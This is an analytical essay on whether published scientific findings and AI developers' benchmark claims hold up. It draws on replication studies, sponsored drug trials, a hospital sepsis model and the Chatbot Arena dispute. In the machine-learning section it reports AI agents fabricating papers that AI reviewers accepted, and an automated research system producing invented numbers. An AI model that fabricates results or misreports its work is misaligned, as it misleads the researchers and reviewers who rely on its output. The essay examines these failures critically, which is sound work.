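A significance threshold of 0.05 can't explain these results by itself unless nearly all the ideas that researchers test are wrong. Suppose half of published positive findings are true. With a false positive rate of 0.05 and a power of 0.8, Bayes' rule implies that only one in 17 tested ideas was true. If researchers instead try five analyses and keep the best, the false positive rate rises to about 0.23, and half of positive findings would be true if nearly one in five tested ideas were. Both explanations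 are possible, but three mechanisms make the second more plausible.

The simplest reason published findings may not hold up is that researchers do not write up null results. This is hard to measure because usually nobody knows how many studies were run. Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits (2014), in *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences*, used a US programme that runs survey experiments for researchers and records every one, so they could trace all 221 studies, whether or not a paper resulted. As Chauhan (2026) summarises their findings in *Dead Science Walking*, strong results were 60 percentage points more likely than null results to be written up, and 40 points more likely to be published. Much of the filtering therefore happened before any editor saw a manuscript.

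Publishing only significant results can exaggerate a real effect even if every researcher is honest. If the true correlation is 0.10, a study of 206 people will reach significance only about 30% of the time, when it measures a correlation of roughly 0.14 or more. If researchers leave the other 70% unpublished, every published estimate is too high by more than a third. Larger replications will then tend to find a smaller effect, as SCORE's did.

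Flexible analysis is another mechanism. The reanalyses by Aczel and colleagues show that competent analysts can reach different conclusions from one dataset, so an author can try several approaches and keep the one that worked, perhaps without seeing this as cheating. The median effect was 0.43 standard deviations in the original studies and 0.35 in the reanalyses. Authors favouring larger effects would produce such a gap, although the reanalysts may have favoured smaller ones. Brodeur and colleagues found a clearer sign in their 110 articles, where the published results clustered just past the significance threshold but the re-analysed results did not.

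The remaining mechanism is selection among labs, which can spread false findings without bias in any single study. Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The Natural Selection of Bad Science*, simulated a population of labs competing for positions. Labs that put less effort into each study could publish more, but with more false positives. Labs that published more were also more likely to produce successors, which copied their methods. Over many generations, effort fell and false findings spread, even though the simulation included no deliberate deception. Adding replication slowed the decline but didn't stop it.

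For evidence from real research, they gathered reviews of statistical power in the social and behavioural sciences over about five decades. Average power to detect a small effect was 24%, and it had not improved despite repeated warnings from statisticians. This fits their model but does not show that selection was the cause, since researchers may have kept samples small because large ones are expensive. The calculation of when a false claim benefits the claimant does not cover this selection mechanism, because it assumes the claimant knows the claim is false.

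### Machine-learning research

Machine learning is the academic field closest to what AI developers do, but nobody has run a project like SCORE for it. The evidence comes from searches for particular errors, which have found that those errors are common but don't give an overall failure rate.

One such error is data leakage, where information from the test gets into the training data, so that a model scores well on questions it has in effect already seen. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in Machine-Learning-Based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) collected reports of leakage from 17 fields, affecting 294 papers. Kapoor and Narayanan also reanalyzed several studies claiming that complex models predict civil wars far better than older statistical methods. Some of the researchers had filled in missing values using the training and test data together. After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected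 the errors, the complex models did not perform substantively better than logistic regression, a decades-old technique.

A new method can also look good because it was compared with a weak alternative. McGreivy and Hakim (2024) reviewed papers that use machine learning to solve the equations of fluid flow. Of the 76 that reported beating a standard numerical method, 60 had used a weak version of that method for comparison. A fair test of speed, for example, should run both methods at the same accuracy. Rerunning a paper's code would not expose this problem, because it would repeat the same unfair comparison.

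*Questionable Practices in Machine Learning* (Leech, Vazquez and colleagues, 2024) lists more than forty practices that can inflate a result without amounting to fraud, such as reporting only the luckiest of several training runs or tuning one's own model more carefully than its competitors. University and company researchers are both tempted to use these practices, but the paper does not measure how often either group does.

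These examples all predate the surge in papers written partly or wholly by AI. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* that ICLR, one of the main AI conferences, received 19,525 valid submissions for 2026 and collected 76,139 reviews, about four per paper. They also cite several audits of automated research, including a 2025 test of the AI Scientist, an early system that runs experiments and writes papers. In that test, five of twelve proposed experiments failed because of coding errors, and four of the seven resulting manuscripts contained wrong or invented numbers. Current systems are much more capable, so those rates are probably out of date.

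Liu and colleagues describe a 2026 audit that used a purpose-built set of AI-generated research projects, some with hidden flaws such as leakage or choosing the metric after seeing the results. An auditor judged 53.7% of cases correctly from the manuscript alone and 81.5% with access to records of the work as well. Most conference reviewers see little more than the manuscript, so better writing may make bad research harder to spot.

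Using AI reviewers does not solve this problem. In another study, researchers had AI agents fabricate papers without running any experiments, and AI reviewers accepted up to 82% of them. Some of these reviewers raised integrity concerns but still gave scores high enough for acceptance. The study is a rare direct measurement of how often reviewers accept bad papers, though it tested only automated reviewers on papers designed to fool them.

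Liu and colleagues contribute a mathematical model of how the problem could sustain itself. In the model, authors choose between exploratory research and low-effort papers designed for acceptance, while reviewers choose between careful checking and quick signals of quality. Low-effort papers increase reviewers' workload, which makes quick signals more attractive, and reliance on those signals makes low-effort papers more likely to succeed. Under some conditions the community can settle into either good or bad habits, and a small reform may fail to move it from bad to good. The researchers chose the inputs for illustration, so the model explains how a conference could get stuck but not whether any has.

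### Using the figures as a baseline

Even odds of replication are a reasonable starting point for a positive finding published in a respected social science journal between 2009 and 2018. The case for using those odds elsewhere is weaker. SCORE left out qualitative research and claims of no effect, and it did not cover physics, medicine as a whole or computer science. Chauhan cites a 2012 report that scientists could confirm only 11 of 53 landmark studies in early-stage cancer research, but the choice of studies can greatly affect such a figure. Practices have also changed since 2018. For instance, more journals now offer registered reports, in which they accept a study before anyone knows the result.

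A replication does not prove a finding true or false. If it fails, the new team may have made a mistake, had bad luck with its sample, or tested people who differ in some way that matters. If it succeeds, both studies may still share a flaw. For example, if a questionnaire meant to measure skill actually measures confidence, every replication that uses it will have the same problem.

Nobody has drawn a comparable sample of developer claims, so SCORE's 49.3% can't be compared with a figure for developers. Lists of exposed exaggerations can't supply that figure, because people notice the claims that went wrong and rarely count the ones that held up. A fair comparison would require listing every claim in a year's release reports, choosing some at random and testing each on new tasks. SCORE's teams could replicate papers that were ten years old, but these testers would have to work quickly, because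 developers often withdraw a model within a year or two, and after that nobody outside the company can test it.

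## What a commercial interest adds

University researchers and drug companies both want their trials to succeed, but only the companies have a product to sell. Medicine has the best evidence on how much that matters, because companies and independent researchers test the same kinds of treatment, and most trial reports list their funders. There is much less evidence on AI, though a few researchers have compared company and university papers.

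### Company-funded and independent trials

Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues pooled the evidence on drugs and medical devices in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a review for Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical research. The current version, from 2017, includes 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies with studies funded in other ways. Together these papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

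Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to find that the sponsor's product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). Lundh and colleagues rated the quality of this evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions. Only four papers compared findings on harm, and their combined estimate was too imprecise to be useful.

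If independent trials favoured a product half the time, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that sponsored trials favoured it about 64% of the time. Assuming both groups tested equally good products, roughly a fifth of the favourable sponsored results would be due to sponsorship. In SCORE, about half of the social science papers failed to replicate. The two figures measure different things in different fields, but they suggest that commercial money adds to a problem that is already large without it.

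The assumption that the products are equally good may be wrong. Companies drop weak candidates before paying for large trials, so their trials might succeed more often even without bias. That would not explain why the review also found that authors' conclusions matched their own results less often in sponsored studies (a ratio of 0.83, from six papers). A better drug should produce better results, but authors would still have no reason to draw conclusions that go beyond those results.

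Poor methods do not explain the gap either. Lundh and colleagues found no difference between sponsored and other studies in how they randomised patients, concealed the allocation or followed patients up. Sponsored studies more often had satisfactory blinding, which keeps patients and doctors from knowing who got which treatment. A reader who checked only these standard signs of quality would have had no reason to trust sponsored studies less.

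The evidence from surgery is more mixed. *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials* lists 11 earlier studies of surgical trials, of which five found a link between sponsorship and positive results and six did not. Only two of the 11 had searched for trials systematically, and neither found a link.

### How a well-run trial can favour its sponsor

Checks on a company-funded trial's methods show whether it answered its question properly, but the company chose the question. *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (Medical Xpress, 2017) reports a list by Cochrane researchers of ways a sponsor can influence a study, which starts with how the sponsor frames the question and ends with "spin" in the conclusions.

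Suppose a company has a new painkiller that is slightly worse than a cheap existing one. It could still get a favourable result in several ways:

- **Comparator:** It could test the drug against a placebo, which even a mediocre painkiller should beat.
- **Dose:** It could give the rival drug at half the usual dose, so that the new drug relieves more pain, or at double the dose, so that the new drug has fewer side effects.
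- **Outcome:** If the new drug works quickly but wears off by evening, it could measure pain after two hours.
- **Population:** It could enrol healthy young adults, who may tolerate the drug better than the elderly patients who will mostly take it.

The choice of comparator is the easiest to document of the ways a commercial interest can influence a trial. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites a 2006 overview in which most industry-funded trials compared the drug with a placebo, another of the company's own drugs or a different dose of the same drug. Such a trial could be randomised, blinded and accurately reported and still not show whether a doctor should switch from a competitor's product.

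An AI developer similarly decides which rival model to compare with, how much computing effort to allow it, which benchmark to use and which tasks to include. Academics can make such choices too, and many fluid-flow papers beat only a weak version of the standard method.

### What the regulator saw and what journals printed

Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, measured how far published results differed from the full record. They obtained the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, involving 12,564 patients, and searched for a journal article on each trial.

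| FDA's verdict on the trial | Trials | Published in line with the verdict | Published as positive despite the verdict | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | none | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

Of the 51 trials published in journals, 48 (94%) appeared positive. In the FDA's files, the rate was 51%. The average benefit over placebo was 0.41 standard deviations in the journals and 0.31 in the files, so the published figure was about a third too high. The drugs did beat placebo overall, which means the effect was real but exaggerated in the journals.

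Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had held back the unpublished trials or journals had rejected them. Journals are harder to blame for the 11 trials in which the drug failed on the main outcome named in advance, but the article presented a different, positive result as the main one. Nine of those 11 articles left out the failed outcome.

The comparison was possible because the FDA had a record of every trial. Companies had to register any trial they meant to use in an application, state beforehand how they would collect and analyse the data, and then submit the results with the raw data, which FDA statisticians analysed themselves. Turner and colleagues therefore knew how many trials there had been and what each was supposed to measure, which readers cannot learn from journals alone.

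Drug companies ran these trials to win approval, so the study has no independent group to compare them with. A rough substitute is the survey-experiment programme that Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits traced, whose researchers were not seeking approval for a drug. In that programme, strong results were 40 percentage points more likely to be published than null ones. For the antidepressants, the gap was 58 points, since 97% of positive trials and 39% of the rest reached a journal in some form. The fields are too different for an exact comparison, but much of this bias can evidently arise even when researchers have no product to sell.

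Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, repeated the analysis for four antidepressants approved between 2008 and 2013. All 15 positive trials were published in journals as positive. Of the 15 others, seven were reported accurately, six were not published, and two appeared only in a combined article that used a different statistical method and reported a positive result. Journals therefore reported 47% of the unfavourable trials accurately, compared with 11% for the older drugs, though the two figures were counted slightly differently. They overstated the average benefit by 0.05, down from 0.10 for the older drugs.

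The remaining problem mostly involved two drugs. Five of the six missing trials tested vilazodone, while every trial of the two newest drugs was published accurately. Turner and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to rules requiring companies to register trials publicly, but add that lawsuits and bad publicity might have led to it even without the rules. Reporting improved while companies still had products to sell, so the amount of distortion a commercial interest produces can change.

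### A hospital AI model and its vendor's figures

An early AI case shows how a vendor's figure can mislead without being false. Epic Systems supplies record-keeping software to more than half of US hospitals and health systems. In 2018 it released a model to warn doctors about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. According to Healthcare Innovation, Epic had developed and validated the model itself, using more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems.

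The usual score for such a model is the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that it rates a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis as higher risk than one who does not. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Epic reported 0.76 to 0.83. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) found an AUC of 0.63 across 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, even though it raised alerts for 18% of all patients.

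University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the gap to how sepsis was defined. Epic had counted patients as having sepsis if the hospital billed for it, and dated onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and ignored alerts that came after treatment had begun, since a doctor learns nothing new from them. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic "isn't wrong in their analysis". Epic had answered an easier question than the one hospitals cared about, much like a drug company choosing a convenient trial outcome. It may have done so only because billing records were easy to use.

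Michigan's result was typical. TechTarget reports that a review by the health system Northwell Health found an average AUC of 0.65 for the sepsis model in outside tests. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports individual results from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis and more patients with several illnesses.

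Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It trained the model on a standard clinical definition of sepsis and let hospitals tune it to their own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems, all of which had tuned it first.

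| Version | AUC reported by Epic | AUC in outside tests |
|---|---|---|
| First (2018) | 0.76–0.83 | 0.63 at Michigan, 0.47–0.83 overall |
| Second (2022) | 0.83–0.86 | 0.82–0.92 |

Epic gave two figures, with the same interest in sales each time, and only one held up. Outside criticism may have pushed the company towards a better definition, though the only evidence for that is the timing. Buyers also need to know that staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis in the next 12 hours, which even the accurate figure does not show.

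Exposure was also slow and had a limited effect. The Michigan study appeared three years after the first version was released, when hundreds of hospitals had already adopted it. In August 2025, four years after the study, more than 100 organisations were still using that version.

### Company and university papers in AI

The largest direct comparison of academic and industry papers in AI concerns documentation. In *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026) used language models to read 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences between 2014 and 2024. They recorded whether each empirical paper documented seven things that help others reproduce the work, including code, data, hardware and experimental setup. They then compared purely academic papers with those that had at least one industry author, item by item, for each conference and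 year.

Academic papers came out ahead in 177 comparisons and industry papers in 200, with one tie. This difference is consistent with chance. Industry papers have been ahead more often since 2018. However, a tiny lead counts the same as a large one under this method, and academic papers stayed ahead on code in most of the comparisons.

Two smaller studies show how large the gap in code sharing can be. In *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?* (2023), Aitken, Abdalla and colleagues examined 100 papers from a 2022 conference on language processing and found public code for 94% of the academic papers and 75% of those with an industry author. *Code Replicability in Computer Graphics* (2020) found code or a working program for 45.4% of academic papers and 31.3% of papers involving industry. Results are much easier to check when the code is available. Coakley and colleagues cite a replication study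 in which researchers reproduced six of seven papers that shared code and data, but only five of 15 that shared data alone.

Aitken and colleagues also provide some evidence on overclaiming. Academic and industry papers claimed record results about equally often. Industry papers reported average improvements more than twice as large in relative terms, but the difference disappeared when the team measured improvements in absolute points. The worst case was an academic paper that claimed a record although its scores averaged 18.8% below the previous best. Aitken and colleagues suggest its authors may have felt they needed a record to get published.

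Nobody seems to have compared matched samples of company and university AI papers to see which hold up better. Similar documentation is weak evidence that they would hold up equally well, because sponsored drug trials also scored about the same as independent ones on most quality measures and still produced more favourable results.

The two groups are also hard to separate. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) found an industry author on 27.65% of language-processing papers, but only 2.68% of all the papers were written entirely by industry authors. About nine in ten papers with an industry author therefore also had authors from elsewhere. Some "academic" papers have undisclosed industry ties. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) found links to industry in half of the prominent papers it examined, though only one in five of all the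 papers disclosed one. This mixing would tend to hide any real difference between the groups.

Companies also choose what to submit to conferences. Coakley and colleagues suggest that the industry papers still appearing there may be essentially academic work, which companies can share because it no longer gives them a competitive advantage. None of these comparisons covers release reports, where a developer has the most to gain from a favourable result.

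### How far the drug evidence applies to AI developers

Antidepressant makers could show journal readers a flattering selection of trials, but the FDA had the full set when it decided whether to approve the drug. AI developers have no comparable duty to register every benchmark before they run it, and they can choose which score to emphasise after seeing them all, so selective reporting is easier for them than for drug companies. Their release reports are therefore unlikely to be more complete than the antidepressant literature was before trial registration.

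Developers' claims about what a general-purpose model can do are easier to retest than claims about drugs. Users can try the model on new tasks within hours of its release, but a doctor cannot tell from a few patients whether a drug beats a placebo. Exaggerated capability claims should therefore survive for less time than exaggerated drug results.

Epic's model was on sale too, but testing it required thousands of patient records and a defensible definition of sepsis. Outsiders can easily retest a model only if they can use it and have a reliable way to tell whether its answers are right. Where they lack either, as with internal models and many safety claims, the developer has the same motive as a drug company to present favourable results, but no regulator holds the complete record of those results.

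## Checking which results a developer reports and which it leaves out

The FDA had a full list of antidepressant trials, but nobody outside an AI company has a full list of the tests it ran. A reader can still learn a good deal from published results in four steps:

1. List the benchmarks in the release report, with the score and settings for each.
2. Compare the list with the developer's previous release and with rivals' recent releases, and note which benchmarks have disappeared.
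3. For each important score, find out how many versions of the model the developer tried and how many times it ran the test.
4. Look for someone else's run of the same test on the same model.

Suppose a developer reported ten benchmarks for its last model, then drops three of them and adds two for the new one. If rivals have dropped the same three because every model now scores near 100%, the omission needs little explanation. If rivals still report one of them, a reader should want to know how the new model scored on it.

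### Comparing the lists

Comparing lists is difficult because developers rarely report the same tests. Baack and colleagues recorded every benchmark that 11 developers highlighted when announcing 139 model releases in 2025, and found 231 of them. Of these, 146 (63.2%) were used by only one developer, and 89 (38.5%) appeared in a single release. The most common benchmark, the mathematics competition AIME 2025, appeared in only 46.8% of the announcements they analysed, and the tenth most common appeared in 24.5%.

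These are percentages of benchmarks, not scores, so a benchmark counts once whether it appears in one announcement or fifty. They therefore make the typical published score look harder to compare than it is.

Developers also differ in how they label benchmarks. LiveCodeBench is a programming benchmark, but only 53.7% of the announcements that featured it presented it as a test of coding. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai sometimes presented it as a test of reasoning. It is therefore safer to match benchmarks by name than by the headings above them. Developers helped create 36 of the benchmarks on which they tested their own models. A developer's own benchmark may be the best test of a new ability, but rivals have less reason to report their scores on it.

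Baack and colleagues' data show that readers often cannot compare models, but proving that developers hid bad results would require the unpublished scores. Developers may have skipped a benchmark for other reasons. An image generator and a coding model need different tests. More than a quarter of the benchmarks came out in 2025 itself, so other developers had little time to adopt them. Baack and colleagues also left out model cards and technical papers, where a developer may have published the rest of its scores. They covered only one year, so they could not study which benchmarks developers had dropped since earlier years.

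Selective reporting can mislead readers even when every published number is accurate. If two models are equally good and luck decides which one scores higher on each of 40 benchmarks, each will win about 20. Each developer could then publish 15 of its wins and appear to lead everywhere, and the two lists would have no benchmarks in common. Many of the lists in the 2025 data look much like this, although honest specialisation would produce the same pattern.

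Leaving out a benchmark is much stronger evidence of concealment if the developer reported it for its last model, rivals still report it, and an outsider then runs it on the new model and gets a disappointing score.

### How many attempts lie behind a score

A developer can also select among versions of a model. Suppose it has 27 equally good versions and tests each once. The scores will differ by luck. If σ is the standard deviation of that luck, about one score in 44 will be more than 2σ too high, so there is nearly an even chance that at least one of the 27 will be. On average, the best of the 27 scores will be 2.0σ too high.

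The developer can remove the whole excess by testing the winning version again and reporting the new score instead of the one it used to choose. The luck in the new test is independent of the luck in the old one, so the new score will be right on average, however many versions the developer tried.

Repeated runs of a single model need the same care, because averaging ten runs reduces the effect of luck on a score, while reporting only the best of ten increases it. A developer that claims a new training method works should also train more than one model with it, since a single success might be a fluke. Whether the developer could make another such model matters less to a customer who buys one finished model.

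Release reports seldom contain enough detail to check any of this. Türkoğlu (2026), in *The novelty exposed*, randomly sampled 40 reports on open-weight models, which anyone can download, and used AI models to extract the evidence from each. Only four reported more than one training run. Eight developers had rerun the rival models under the same conditions as their own, while 22 had copied some or all of the rivals' scores from elsewhere. Copying makes a small lead hard to interpret, though it doesn't always favour the developer, since the rival probably chose settings that suited its own model.

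Türkoğlu also counted 73 claims that some part of a model's design or training was new. For 19 of them, the developer compared models with and without the new part while keeping size and training data the same. For 34, the developer made no comparison at all. Türkoğlu points out that an untested claim may still be true. The sample did not include closed models such as Claude or GPT, whose developers usually disclose less about training.

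### The Chatbot Arena dispute

The best-documented case of testing many versions involves Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard. Visitors type a question, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The operator, now called Arena, turns the votes into scores. A model with a 100-point lead over another would win about 64% of the votes between them.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) combined records of about 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. The released records left out private tests of unreleased models, so the team sampled 5,864 contests from the website between January and March 2025 and prompted the anonymous models to identify their developers. They attributed 27 private models to Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and 10 to Google. They found another 16 from Meta on a separate leaderboard for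 image tasks.

Models can name the wrong developer when asked who made them, so some of these attributions may be mistaken. Singh and colleagues also had no access to the private scores, so they could not measure how many points Meta gained by choosing among its 27 versions.

The last column shows the possible gain from luck alone, which is easier to work out. Singh and colleagues calculated that a score based on 3,000 votes has a standard error of 6.34 points. Each figure in the column is 6.34 multiplied by the average number of standard errors by which the highest score among several equally good versions exceeds their true score.

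| Equally good versions tested | Average excess of the best score | In Arena points, at 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56σ | 3.6 |
| 5 | 1.16σ | 7.4 |
| 10 | 1.54σ | 9.8 |
| 27 | 2.00σ | 12.7 |
| 50 | 2.25σ | 14.3 |

A 12.7-point lead means winning 51.8% of votes instead of 50%. Few users would notice the difference, but it can change a model's rank. Singh and colleagues secretly submitted two identical copies of a model made by Cohere, where many of them worked. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them.

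Arena correctly replied that the margins of error overlapped, so there was no evidence of a real difference. With margins of about 21 points either way, two identical copies would typically score about 12 points apart. But the experiment's point was that a developer could keep the higher score and withdraw the other.

The two sides also argued about simulations. Singh and colleagues reported a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one part of their paper and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. In *Feedback on Figure 7*, its technical response, Arena objected that the result depended entirely on how much variation the team had assumed between versions. Arena put the effect at around 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. For 50 identical versions, the appendix to Singh and colleagues' paper gives 17.7 points, but it uses an approximation that overestimates the gain for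 so few versions. The exact figure is 14.3, so the two sides' estimates of the gain from luck alone differ by only about three points.

The real disagreement is about versions that differ in quality. Suppose their true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, as in an illustration by Singh and colleagues. The variance from real differences is then 400 (20²), and the variance from luck is about 40 (6.34²). The best-scoring of 27 versions would be about 42 points above the average version. Luck would account for an eleventh of that lead, or about 4 points, and the other 38 would remain on a fresh test. Arena therefore has a good argument that "helping select the best model is part of a benchmark's job".

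However, the 38 points show only that Arena's voters prefer that version. In another experiment, Singh and colleagues trained versions of a small model with different amounts of data from the leaderboard. When that data made up 70% of the training mix, the model's win rate on a set of 500 Arena questions rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, while its score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell from 66.5% to 65.9%. Arena objected that an AI judge, not human voters, had marked the answers. Even so, the result suggests that a developer can make a model much better at this kind of question without improving it elsewhere.

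Llama 4 shows how this can mislead the public. Meta's entry took second place on Arena's leaderboard, according to the conference abstract of *The Leaderboard Illusion*. In a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), Arena explained that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and that Meta should have made this clearer. Meta released a different version to the public, so more votes on the customised entry would not have helped people judge the model they could download.

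Both sides had a stake in the dispute, since Cohere's models compete on the leaderboard and Arena's reputation depends on it. Singh and colleagues disclosed their interest and argued that only a few favoured companies knew they could test many versions. Arena answered that any provider could do so and that its policy had been public since March 2024. That policy (LMSYS, 2024) did describe testing unreleased models and sharing the results privately with the provider. But Arena also promised in its reply to state explicitly that providers could test several versions, which suggests that the old wording had not made this clear.

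Arena has since adopted tighter rules that deal with both lucky scores and switched models. Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), a model that went through anonymous testing has only a preliminary score until enough new votes arrive after its release. A developer that wants a score listed before release must confirm in writing that the tested model is the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can test it again.

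Arena's public scores do not show how many versions a developer tried. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every private score permanently and to cap the number of private versions, for example at three at once. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, wanted a footnote giving the number of versions behind each top score and how they performed. Under Arena's later policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a provider can still test several versions privately, and Arena sends the results only to that provider. Readers can trust the scores more than they could in early 2025, but they still can't tell how far a developer shaped its model to suit the voters.

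### Looking for an outside rerun

The most direct way to check a published score is to have someone else rerun the test. Epoch AI, a research organisation, compared published scores with its own results for eight leading models, each from a different developer, on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions.

| Model | Published score (%) | Epoch's score (%) | Difference | Epoch's standard error |
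|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 |
| Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 |

None of the differences was statistically significant, and Epoch AI concluded that systematic overestimation is rare. This is good evidence against gross inflation but much weaker evidence against small exaggerations, which a test of one model at a time would usually miss. With a standard error of 2.7 points, such a test would detect a 3-point exaggeration only about one time in five, and a 5-point exaggeration slightly less than half the time.

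Combining the models gives a more sensitive test. I leave out Mistral's model because Mistral had not published a score, and Epoch instead used a third party's figure that Mistral had endorsed. For the other seven, the average excess is 1.1 points. If the errors are independent, the standard error of that average is 1.0, and the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.9 to 3.1. The data are therefore consistent with honest reporting and with an average inflation of 3 points, but they rule out an average of 5.

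The errors are probably not independent, because Epoch and the developers used the same questions. Epoch's standard errors are about as large as they would be if the 198 questions were a random sample of all possible science questions. But if those questions are unusually easy for a model, both Epoch's score and the developer's score rise, and the difference between them stays the same. The uncertainty about the difference is therefore smaller than the table suggests.

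For example, suppose a model always gets the same result on 160 of the questions and has a 50% chance of answering each of the other 38 correctly. The score from one run would have a standard deviation of about 1.6 points. If each developer published one run and Epoch averaged many, the standard error of the seven-model average would be about 0.6 points, and the excess of 1.1 points would be close to statistically significant.

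If Epoch's prompts or settings were slightly worse than the developers' own, that shared error would instead raise all seven differences, and averaging would not remove it. The 1.1-point excess could therefore come from mild selection, better elicitation or chance. An excess that small would matter only when two models have nearly equal scores.

A single benchmark cannot show how honest developers are in general. GPQA Diamond is public and popular, so a developer that inflated its score could expect someone to notice. It would be less likely to get caught if it used a benchmark it had made itself, or one that needs its own testing software. A rerun also cannot detect training on the test questions, which would raise both the reported score and the rerun score, and it cannot identify benchmarks that a developer left out.

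Newer evidence covers far more results but is harder to interpret. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) assembled about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their results differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases.

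That looks much worse than Epoch's comparison, but a difference could go in either direction and may not involve a developer. Different settings could explain many of the gaps, but readers usually cannot check this because 96.5% of the results lacked at least one basic detail needed to reproduce them. When a developer and an outsider had both reported a result, outsiders supplied these details 16.6% of the time and developers 0.0%.

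Reruns also take time. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) puts the delay between a model's release and independent verification at weeks to months. Until a developer's score is verified, a reader could treat it as preliminary, as Arena now treats scores from private testing.

### Studies that never appear

Readers can notice a missing benchmark when a developer's rivals report it, but they can't tell that a whole study is missing if the company never disclosed it. In *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development*, Ezell and Bucknall used the history of the tobacco, drug and chemical industries to describe how companies can hide risks. A company can influence which studies take place, control who sees the results, shape how far people trust the evidence, or avoid acknowledging a risk. The paper describes what AI companies might do, but it does not measure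 how often they do it.

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, looked for gaps in what companies publish by collecting 9,439 generative AI papers from five companies and six US universities, dated January 2020 to March 2025. Only 4% of the company papers addressed high-stakes problems in products already in use, such as misinformation, medical and financial uses, or persuasion. They argue that companies have commercial reasons to avoid these subjects.

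The university figure was 6%, however, so most of the gap cannot come from companies protecting their products. University researchers may avoid these subjects because only the companies have data on how people use their models. Strauss and colleagues also excluded system cards, where companies publish some of their safety work. Counting published papers cannot distinguish a study that a company suppressed from one that nobody started. Academics also leave studies unpublished, especially those with null results.

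Press reports give more direct evidence, though much of it comes from unnamed staff or from one side of a lawsuit:

- **Google DeepMind:** The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that the company had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Current and former staff described a growing reluctance to publish work that rivals could use or that made its Gemini models look worse than competitors. The company replied that it remained committed to research and that its new policies preserved its teams' ability to publish.
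- **OpenAI:** Wired reported in December 2025 that the company had become more guarded about publishing research on the economic harm AI might do. OpenAI replied that it had expanded its economic research.
- **Meta:** Reuters reported in November 2025 on court filings about a study in which people who gave up Facebook for a week felt less depressed and anxious. The plaintiffs alleged that Meta had buried the finding. Meta replied that it had stopped the study because the method was flawed. This case concerned social media, not AI models.

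The type of result a developer withholds matters more here than the reason for withholding it. If DeepMind delays a paper on a new training method, its rivals lose a useful idea, but customers are no worse informed about Gemini. Withholding a comparison in which Gemini did badly would make the published comparisons too favourable to Gemini, and readers could not correct for this by reading the published papers more closely.

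### How to read silence

Economists have a theory about what readers should infer from a missing result. In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that sceptical buyers can force sellers to disclose everything, even when no law requires it.

Suppose developers' scores on a test are 50, 60, 70, 80 or 90, all equally likely, and each developer can publish its score or stay silent. If nobody published, buyers would assume the average, 70, so developers with 80 or 90 would do better by publishing. Silence would then imply a score of 50, 60 or 70. Buyers would assume 60, and the developers with 70 would publish too. The assumed score would fall to 55, and those with 60 would publish. Only the developers with 50 would stay silent, and buyers would correctly infer that any silent developer had scored 50.

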